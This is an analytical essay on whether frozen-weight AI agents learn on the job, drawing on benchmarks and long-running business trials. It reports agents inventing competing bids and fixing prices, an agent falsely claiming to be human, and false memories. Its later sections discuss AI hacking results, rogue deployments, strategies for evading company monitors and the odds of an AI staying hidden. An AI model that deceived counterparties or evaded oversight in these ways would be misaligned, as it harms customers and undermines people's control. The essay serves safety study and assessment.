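ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how quickly a player can work out something new. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, but AI models could solve almost none when the test came out in March 2026. That spring GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize Foundation figures cited in ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Within months the best models had completed almost all of it, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

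| Model | Listed in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100.00% |

Some of this rise comes from a change in the test software. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 scored so low partly because the official harness discarded its reasoning after every action. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two setups for Astra, the version of GPT-6 it covers in most detail. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories. The fairest comparison between the two generations is therefore 7.8% for GPT-5.6 against 62.7% for Astra, still a very large improvement in two months.

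With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, while with notes alone it never got above 62.7%. The weights were the same in both setups, so the model's notes must have left out things it needed, and more reasoning effort didn't make up for the loss.

ARC Prize also counted actions, so the test directly measures sample efficiency. It had tested about 500 members of the public. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. Patel and Greenblatt both assumed in 2025 that models learn less from each example than people do. That is still true of training, but in these games a frozen model needed less experience to learn than most people did.

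The games are a narrow case, however. Their rules never change, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal to find. ARC Prize itself says they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Some of the games are public, so developers may have trained models on similar ones. Models also don't need to retain anything they learn from one game to the next, so the benchmark tests fast learning within a session. It doesn't show whether a model would get better at its job over six months.

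Epoch AI designed a test that is closer to learning a job. A model plays the opening of Earthborne Rangers, a little-known board game, ten times in a row. It can carry forward only its notes and automatic summaries of its earlier play. Each playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The launch report, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), found little sign of learning.

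That finding held for about three months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page explains how the group now separates learning from skill. Epoch takes the better score from the last two of a model's ten playthroughs and subtracts the better score from a separate run of only two playthroughs, in which the model has to do its best from the start. In July the difference was close to zero or negative. By October, Opus 5.5 achieved 5 more of the 21 objectives with practice in one version of the test, and other leading models achieved 2 or 3 more.

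Their learning still had weaknesses. In July, outside auditors found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI tried 18 playthroughs but dropped them because the extra practice made little difference. A different problem arose when GPT-6 Astra found a card that let it avoid most of the planning the game normally requires. It got a perfect score in more than half its attempts, and Epoch AI banned the card. The best human player had used the same trick, so the ban arguably removed a good example of learning.

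*EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, found a similar flattening over a longer stretch of continuous work. Agents spent 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. Their average score after t hours closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S_max is the level the score approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how sharply the curve bends. For Claude Opus 4.8 the values were 0.55, 0.8 hours and 0.93. These give a score of 30% after one hour and 51% after twelve. If the curve continued to hold, another twelve hours would add only about two points. ByteDance calls this learning from the environment, but an agent with more time can also make more attempts and check its work more often, and the curve alone can't tell these apart.

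### Where the results conflict

The two studies of memory software used different baselines, so their results can both be true. Asawa and colleagues found that most memory software did worse than keeping the full history. Tablan and colleagues found that their system raised success by more than half, but they compared it with an agent that remembered nothing. A fairer test would compare their system with the same agent given transcripts of its earlier conversations, with the corrections attached. The ARC-AGI-3 results favour keeping more of the original material, at least while it fits in the context window.

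The studies also disagree about whether stronger models learn more from experience. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% with its full history, while the smaller Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4%, although the margins of error overlap. But if we apply the gain formula to the banking study's averages, Sonnet 5 achieved 20% of the available improvement from corrections, while the much weaker Mistral Large achieved 11%. Epoch AI likewise reports that more capable models take better notes and learn more from practice.

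Epoch AI's evidence deserves more weight because it is the most recent and covers the most capable models. If it is right, ordinary progress is already making frozen-weight agents better learners, as Greenblatt expected, and the low gains from early 2026 are out of date. But a board game with fixed rules is an easy setting to learn in. The poker and survival series from *Continual Learning Bench* would be a harder test, because the poker opponent changes style and the agent in the survival series is not told how well it is doing.

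## What agents left running for weeks or months learned and failed to learn

Learning to run a real business is harder than learning a board game, because the results of different decisions arrive late and mixed together, and some customers try to get things for nothing. Since 2025, the San Francisco startup Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of vending machines, a store, a café and several radio stations, and left them running for weeks or months. The agents ran on ordinary models with frozen weights. Several of the businesses lost money, and the people who set them up have described the mistakes in enough detail to show where the agents failed to learn.

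An agent that repeats a mistake may have stored nothing, stored the wrong lesson, or stored the right lesson and failed to apply it. In the invoicing case, an assistant that never opens its memory file will repeat its mistake even if the file contains the right line. If the file contains a false note that the client dislikes paying much, the assistant might start charging too little. More storage helps an agent that kept nothing, but it can make things worse for one that trusts a false note.

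### The simulated vending machine

Andon Labs started with a simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a virtual vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent emailed wholesalers, set prices and told a sub-agent when to restock. Another model wrote the wholesalers' replies. The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save any information in a scratchpad and two databases. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. One person also tried the task for five hours.

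| Player | Average final worth | Days until sales stopped | Days until context was full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | 86 | 52 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | Still selling on day 67 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | 35 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the person on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, usually for a trivial reason. An agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed on the morning of that day that the goods had arrived. Its sub-agent tried to restock the machine and reported an error, because the delivery came later in the day. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead decided that the business had failed, announced its closure, and reported the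 continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent legal threats whose deadlines shrank from thirty days to one second.

These agents had drawn a false conclusion and kept building on it. Their alarmed messages stayed in the context and probably made further alarmed messages more likely. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered in one run, after it noticed the date on an old delivery email and realised that the goods had arrived after its attempt to restock.

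A full context window was an obvious suspect, but Backlund and Petersson found little sign of it. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Squaring it gives

0.167² ≈ 0.03

so the timing of one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went on selling for 51 days after its context was full, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before that point. Nine averages can't rule out a modest connection. But when the researchers varied how much history GPT-4o mini could see, the agents with more of it did worse, which is hard to square with the idea that they failed for lack of room.

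Claude 3.5 Sonnet also stored lessons that it never retrieved. Every day it wrote a long summary in its scratchpad, covering sales, stock and how the day had gone. Writing the summaries may still have helped it reason. In its best run, it worked out from its own sales that weekends were busier, which the human player had missed. This was learning from experience, but the lesson lasted only as long as the run.

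### Claude's first shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved the experiment to a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius ran the shop for about a month. It chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. It had tools for keeping notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

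Claudius offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius praised the point and, after more discussion, announced that it would simplify its prices and drop discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. It also turned down $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink, which sell online for $15. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others followed, Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. That purchase caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

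Anthropic's account doesn't establish why the discounts came back. Claudius may not have recorded its decision to stop them, or it may have made a note and not looked at it. It may also have remembered the decision and still given in when the next customer asked. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to please, and better note-taking would not fix that. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to check whether the note existed and whether Claudius opened it before offering the discount.

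At the end of March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, then claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and red tie. When Anthropic employees objected, it sent the company's security team a series of alarmed emails. Its notes then recorded a meeting with that team that never took place, in which it was told that somebody had altered it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After giving this explanation, Claudius went back to normal.

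Claudius did learn some things from its customers. When one employee suggested taking advance orders for unusual items, it launched a "Custom Concierge" service to do so. It also learned from the tungsten craze that people wanted metal objects. This was true, but acting on it lost Claudius a good deal of money.

### How the shop improved

Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), shows that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared by December 2025. Claudius had a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. It now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later on 4.5. The operators had given it a customer database, a proper web browser, reminders, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost.

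One of the most effective changes was prompting Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering requests. It used to reply with a low price and an optimistic delivery time, and checking made its prices higher and its delivery times longer, but also more realistic. Anthropic compares such rules to institutional memory. But the operators noticed the pattern and wrote the rule, and they also displayed the cost of each item after Claudius had kept selling at a loss. In the notation of the update rule, s improved a great deal, but people performed most of the update U.

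Claudius also got a manager, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of Cash, which had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because it ran on the same model. An agent that only designed merchandise was more useful, probably because its job was clearly separate.

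Part of the improvement came from customers growing tired of pressing Claudius for deals. The operators also kept changing the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Petersson later said the vending machines struggled at first and were workable about six months later. Better models and human redesign contributed far more to that progress than anything Claudius wrote down.

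The shop's agents remained easy to fool. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Anthropic then let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test a machine in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000 and went broke by ordering items that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters also talked it into giving away its entire stock.

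The newsroom was the closest of these trials to a contest with opponents who adapt, because the reporters could keep trying new stories on the agent until one worked. An agent that could not resist reporters who only wanted free goods would have done badly against people defending a government. However, the agent was a 2025 model, and more recent models are harder to persuade.

### False notes in a game and a village

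In February 2025, Anthropic began another long trial, a public stream called Claude Plays Pokémon. Claude played *Pokémon Red*, a 1996 role-playing game that takes a child a few weeks. The harness summarised the game so far whenever the context filled up, and Claude could edit a store of notes about places and tactics, so it could keep playing for tens of thousands of actions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three of the game's eight badges, whereas a model from the year before had failed to leave the first house. Later that spring, Claude Opus 4 wrote itself a navigation guide.

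Notes could also hold Claude back. In one case it recorded the wrong coordinates for the exit from a forest, then searched the small area around them for hours. Without the note it would have wandered and might have found the exit by accident. Claude was slow to treat its failed attempts as evidence that the note was wrong.

In AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage launched in April 2025, agents from several companies each have a computer and share a group chat. They work for weeks on goals such as raising money for charity. Saved memories let them resume a project the next day, but some of those memories were false. While planning an event, the agents spent hours on a contact list that had never existed. When one agent mentions such a list in the chat, others can copy the claim into their notes and then appear to confirm it. Pooled learning could spread mistakes in the same way unless somebody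 checks that each lesson is true.

### A store and a café in 2026

Andon Labs found vending machines too easy and moved on to larger businesses. It took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock and hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs on guaranteed pay (Fortune, 2026).

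*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of Luna's workers was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, though it was still stored in memory. It gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action under the contract. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

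The café in Stockholm, which opened in mid-April 2026, shows what happens when an agent stores too little. Its manager, Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, arranged the electricity, found staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that none of the café's dishes used. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) quotes an interview in which Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited context window. She said that Mona completely forgets an old order once it drops out of the window. The orders were presumably still in Mona's email, but Mona didn't check.

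By May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Much of the money had gone on one-off setup costs. Mona's mistakes also caused trouble for other people. When it needed to change an order, it would send suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY", a habit the programmer Simon Willison objected to. Willison (2026) compares this with AI Village, whose agents had annoyed the programmer Rob Pike with an unsolicited thank-you email, and argues that a person should approve any action that affects outsiders.

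Andon Labs dealt with Mona's problems by replacing its model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.5. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) said that Gemini had once agreed to a 99% discount and that GPT-5.5 was much harder to manipulate. GPT-5.5 even refused to give a free item to an influencer who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers, which might have been a good deal. The café seemed to do better under GPT-5.5, but Gemini had run it during the opening, when newspaper stories brought in unusual customers, and Petersson's chart left out fixed costs. Mona became stricter about discounts when the model changed, and there is no sign that Gemini would have learned to be stricter from its 99% mistake.

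GPT-5.5 made a subtler error when the team asked it to justify the café's opening hours. It concluded from the sales records that the hours were ideal because nobody had bought anything outside them, but the café had never been open at other times. If the agent saves that conclusion, every further week of records will seem to support it, and a better memory will only make the agent more confident. To learn whether people want coffee at seven in the morning, it has to open at seven for a while.

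Even a sensible experiment would be slow. In November 2026, Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported that most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and that the cost of running the model often equalled or exceeded the day's revenue. Suppose that purchases vary randomly around 10 a day and a change in opening hours raises the average to 11. Over n days before the change and n days after it, the expected difference is n purchases and the random variation is about √(21n). For the difference to be twice the variation,

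n = 2√(21n), so n = 84

The café would need to run its old opening hours for twelve weeks and the new ones for another twelve to be reasonably sure of a 10% improvement. A human owner would need to run the test for just as long, but could also talk to people in the street and draw on years of experience of when Swedes drink coffee.

The San Francisco store was also still losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The agents running Andon Labs' radio stations showed some initiative, such as selling an advertising slot for $250, but they spent their income almost as soon as it arrived, partly on new songs. Petersson saw few signs of long-term investment. None of these businesses had a matching human-run business to compare it with, and many new cafés and shops run by people also lose money in their first year.

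### Newer models in the simulation

Scores in the simulation have risen a lot. Vending-Bench 2 covers a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 led in July 2026 with an average of $11,182 over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. Opus 5 made about 18% of that. The estimate assumes about $206 a day for 302 days, and nobody has shown that a person would earn it. Andon Labs thinks models now stay coherent for much longer but don't analyse the business well enough to reach the top score.

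Petersson's team was surprised when Claude Opus 4.8 and the first Claude Fable both scored below the older Opus 4.7. For Opus 4.8, Petersson pointed to Anthropic's statement that it had removed a part of the training meant to develop business skills. If that explains the drop, much of the skill the benchmark measures comes from training before release, which Patel calls pre-baking, and a simulated year of practice did not make up for the missing training.

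Some of the money came from conduct that an honest employer would not want. In Arena, a version in which several agents run competing machines, Petersson's team saw them fix prices. Agents also falsely claimed to have cheaper offers from other suppliers, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented such bids. The final bank balance includes this money, and it does not separate what the agent knew on the first day from what it learned during the year. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark with machines at several sites, examines how performance changes over time, on the grounds that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded.

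### Separating experience from everything else

Each real business is a single run, so chance affects what we learn from it. If Luna had hired a punctual worker, nobody would have discovered that it had lost track of its own policy. The agents also had a lot of help. Andon Labs had seven vending machines in offices by August 2025, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that staff would help with ordering and restocking for a fee. In Project Vend, people also stepped in when customers had talked the agents into trouble. Such help makes a business look more capable than its agent, while employees who enjoy tricking the agent make it look worse than it might in an ordinary office.

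The results from the store and from the café's first months also come from models much weaker than the best of December 2026 (Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, respectively). Long trials are even rarer in research. The AI system that solved a Millennium Prize problem needed only 88 hours, so its success is little evidence of what an agent would retain after three months in a laboratory.

Petersson's team has a partial workaround for the problem of single runs. It copies a real business at a chosen moment, including everything the agent has accumulated, and continues each copy as a simulation. The team first did this after a radio station run by Gemini granted a listener's request for a song associated with Nazi marches. The team replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials, Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5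 in none. A model that refused all 25 times could still have a true failure rate of up to about 11%, but 25 trials are far more informative than one incident.

The same method could measure learning. Andon Labs could copy the store after six months, delete Luna's notes from half the copies, and compare the profits. Any extra profit in the copies with notes would be the value of Luna's experience, like the gain in *Continual Learning Bench*. Other copies could keep the notes and run on a newer model, which would show how much a better model adds. But the customers in the copies would be simulated, so what Luna had learned about its real regulars would help only if the simulated customers behaved like them.

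## What frozen-weight systems have done without learning on the job

The agents that ran Andon Labs' shops and café had trouble using what they should have learned from months of business. Other models with fixed weights have done far better at breaking into computer networks, a task that takes hours. Those results are the strongest evidence that an AI can gain a dangerous kind of power without learning on the job.

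### A hardened network for $168

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never managed it. The institute is a government body that tests leading AI models, and Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault ended its twelfth. Twelve successes out of twelve could include some luck, but a model with a true success rate below 78% would do that well less than about 5% of the time, since

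0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

In earlier networks, the institute had deliberately left a weak route for models to find. This time it left none, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The institute told the models to gain administrative control of the research systems but gave them no login details. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

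Both Astra models did original security research along the way, forming hypotheses, testing them and combining what they found out about different systems. The institute had not seen this in its earlier networks. The models learned a lot about one network, but they did it in context, and the knowledge did not have to outlast the run. GPT-6.2 Astra in effect worked out twelve times how to get in, and at $168 a time, forgetting hardly mattered. Forgetting matters more for a bookkeeping assistant, because each time it has to rediscover a client's £10,000 rule, an invoice is rejected and the client loses some patience.

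Several conditions made the attack easier. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. Automatic software protected the machines, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. A configuration mistake by the institute also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, so they started roughly where an attacker with an existing foothold would. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a small network is easier to navigate but also offers fewer ways in.

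The configuration mistake weakens the result as evidence about outside attackers, but it matters less for a takeover, because an AI that already works for a company has a foothold there. The missing security team is a much more serious limitation. Thesis9 notes that the test does not show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access on a live network. However, the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget or better software around the model might improve them.

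### From April to November

Seven months earlier, the best model had struggled with a much easier network called The Last Ones. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on it that would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The network was weakly defended, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

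| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The institute considers Zero Energy significantly harder but can't put a number on the difference, so the table doesn't give a rate of progress. The speed still surprised the people who built the test. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that they had spent five months on it and that their chief executive had expected it to hold "a lot longer".

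Other measurements also show rapid progress. The institute tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that leading models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes its estimate from February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months before, the institute had put the doubling time at 8 months. The difference is large over a year:

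2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9, whereas 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

These figures are for models working alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many agents that shared their results reached milestones that none of them could have reached alone. Agents can therefore pool at least some of their experience even without a way to merge it into shared weights.

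### Starting an unauthorised deployment and keeping it going

Breaking in is only the first step of a takeover. The best evidence about what might happen next comes from METR's May 2026 assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether AI agents could set up a "rogue deployment", its term for a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

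METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

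The motive was fairly mundane, since training rewards agents for finishing tasks, or for appearing to, and an agent with unauthorised computing power could finish more of them (Wiblin, 2026). METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile Claude. He thought the company might well miss any single harmful action. But an agent would need many actions to achieve anything important, and he expected the company to catch it within days, or weeks at most, and to reverse most of what it had done. To survive an investigation, the agent would have to keep records consistent across many separate systems. Wiblin adds that at Anthropic and OpenAI two people must approve any access to a model's weights, so an agent could not simply copy itself elsewhere.

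Another obstacle is that the most capable models have to reason in words to solve hard problems, and monitoring software can read those words. The companies' monitoring varied in quality, and Rein got past Anthropic's with modest effort. However, METR concluded that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they could also have read his notes. This is a particular problem for an agent with frozen weights, because whatever it learns about its overseers has to stay in its context or its files, where the overseers can look for it.

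Rein also compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for evading the company's monitoring. Anthropic's best models scored close to chance when asked to tell them apart. Rein had learned the difference over three weeks in the building, and he believed that models with the right knowledge could exploit many of the weaknesses fairly easily. This supports the premise that power depends on facts about particular institutions that are missing from training data. But the models may also have lacked general judgement. METR found that agents were weak at strategy, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do, and some of their mistakes would have been obvious at any company. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving a model a full description of how the company's systems work and testing whether it then identified the effective strategies more accurately.

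### One success or no failures

Hacking and holding power reward reliability in different ways. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At the April success rate on The Last Ones, p = 0.3, the chance of at least one success is 83% in five attempts and 97% in ten. Repeated attempts therefore make an unreliable model a fairly reliable attacker, if its failures don't alert anyone.

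An AI that has to stay hidden needs every day to go well. If people discover and remove it with probability h on any given day, its chance of lasting d days is

(1 − h)ᵈ

Rein's estimate of days or weeks is consistent with a daily risk, h, of around 10%. At that rate the AI has a 48% chance of lasting a week and a 4% chance of lasting a month. To have even odds of lasting six months, it would need to reduce h to about 0.4%. These numbers are only illustrative, since the daily risk would change as the deployment grew and as people started looking for it.

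Learning on the job would help an AI reduce h, just as a person in hiding notices near misses and changes her habits. A frozen-weight agent can also write down the near misses it recognises, but in the business trials agents easily overlooked or misread their own notes. The defenders learn too, and Anthropic took at most a day to fix one of the gaps Rein found.

An AI could instead accept that people will keep removing it and break in again each time. At $168 a network, it could afford to do this very often. The repeated break-ins would be a serious and expensive nuisance, and they might be enough for sabotage. But a government or company that keeps expelling an intruder is still making its own decisions. To rule through such an institution, the AI would need the institution's staff to follow its instructions for months while other people tried to stop them, and none of these tests involved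 anything similar.

The tests also suited the models because hacking gives quick feedback and relies mostly on general knowledge. METR found the same pattern in engineering. When progress was easy to check, as in finding security flaws, agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks. They did much worse when trial and error was difficult or risky. Wiblin adds that such work is also harder to train for, so the weakness may come from training rather than from an inability to learn after release.

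METR's evidence predates both Astra models. Better general reasoning could have improved these models' stealth and strategy as well as their hacking. Zero Energy can't show whether it did, because a model gained nothing there by avoiding detection. In April the institute said it planned to build networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Even these would need to run for weeks, with defenders free to change their methods, to show whether a frozen-weight agent can keep up with the changes.

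### Retraining between releases

Nearly all the progress since April came from new versions of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed on Zero Energy, but the later Astra models succeeded. A copy of Sol that had spent the autumn attacking practice networks and keeping notes would probably still have failed, although nobody has tried this.

Retraining a model for the next release is a slow form of learning from experience. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment (staying closer to what people have authorised) to changes in its pre-training data and in how its answers were graded during reinforcement learning. The company also checks that the new model resists jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) found in previous rounds of testing. A developer that works like this is learning on the job, even if its deployed models stay frozen. The hacking results therefore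 show that a deployed model can be dangerous without itself continuing to learn, but not how long one frozen version would stay dangerous if people stopped improving it and began to study its weaknesses.

An AI that openly turned against people would lose its developer's help. The developer might use records of its behaviour to train a successor to resist it. An AI hoping to benefit from the next release would also have to consider that retraining can change a model's aims as well as its skills.

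If people instead came to depend on AI systems gradually, the help would continue until those people objected and the developer sided with them. After that, the AI would have to rely on its notes, or find a way to change its own weights or train a replacement.

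## Experiments that update the weights from experience

Developers can update a released model's weights with the same gradient step that trained it, applied to records of what the model has done since its release. This usually makes the model worse, for two separate reasons.

One reason is that nobody knows which parts of the record the model should imitate. Suppose the invoicing assistant drafts forty invoices in a week. Clients send back three and pay the rest, including one with an arithmetic error that nobody noticed. Plain training makes everything in the record more likely, so it would reinforce the error and the rejected drafts along with the good ones. The other reason is catastrophic forgetting.

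### What new training does to old knowledge

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, then tested it on unrelated questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89%, from an already low score of about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Khurram Javed told Sequoia Capital that the damage is worst when a model updates on one example at a time. Updating on large batches of examples from many users reduces the damage, and the programming tool Cursor retrains its models this way. But an assistant at a single firm has only one stream of experience to learn from.

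*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to words that never appear in the new training text. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary at each step, and training pushes down the scores of tokens that don't appear. Each push is tiny but always downward, and Adam, a common training algorithm, scales it up to a full-sized change. A small correction to Adam removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, with models of 160 million to 12 billion weights. The correction might help with one firm's invoices, which use a narrow vocabulary, but much of the forgetting would remain.

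Larger models may forget more, as *CLaaS* (2026) also notes, but *Thomson* (2026) describes them as gradually losing particular abilities instead of suddenly collapsing. In a deployed agent, a gradual loss may go unnoticed until someone needs the missing ability.

Some of the lost knowledge may be recoverable. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that when facts were written into models one after another, a forgotten fact sometimes left a trace in the probabilities, even though the model no longer gave the right answer. Replaying old examples also helps, but the number of examples to replay grows as the model learns more.

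### Changing only a small part of the model

A low-rank adapter, usually called LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's grids of weights, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, thin grid and A is a short, wide one. For a W of 2,048 by 2,048 and an adapter of rank 8, A and B together hold 2 × 2,048 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, less than 1% of the 4.2 million in W. The developer can remove the adapter and get the old model back, but then loses the lessons too. While the adapter is in place it can still interfere with old knowledge. In Lin and colleagues' test, the score on unrelated questions fell by 71% with an adapter, not much better than with full training.

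Their own method changes even less at a time. They replaced one layer of the model with a memory of a million slots, of which each token reads only a few. When a new fact arrives, the training software counts which slots the model reads while processing it. It then scores each slot by

(share of reads that went to this slot) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

where N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and n is how many of them also used the slot. With N = 1,000, a slot that every batch uses gets log(1) = 0, so training leaves it alone. A slot that only nine batches use gets a multiplier of log(1,001 / 10) ≈ 4.6. The software updates the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes the rest of the model.

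Lin and colleagues found that this taught the model at least as many of the facts, while its score on other questions fell by only 11%. They had trained the comparison methods with a different algorithm, but their method also caused less forgetting when all the methods used the same one. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added such a memory to an existing model. This suggests that developers wouldn't have to train a new model from scratch, though the model in the paper had only half a billion weights.

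The lessons in these tests were mostly facts, which an agent could look up in a file. Lin and colleagues hope their method will let agents improve with experience at programming, where looking things up helps less, but they have not tested that.

### Updating parts at different speeds

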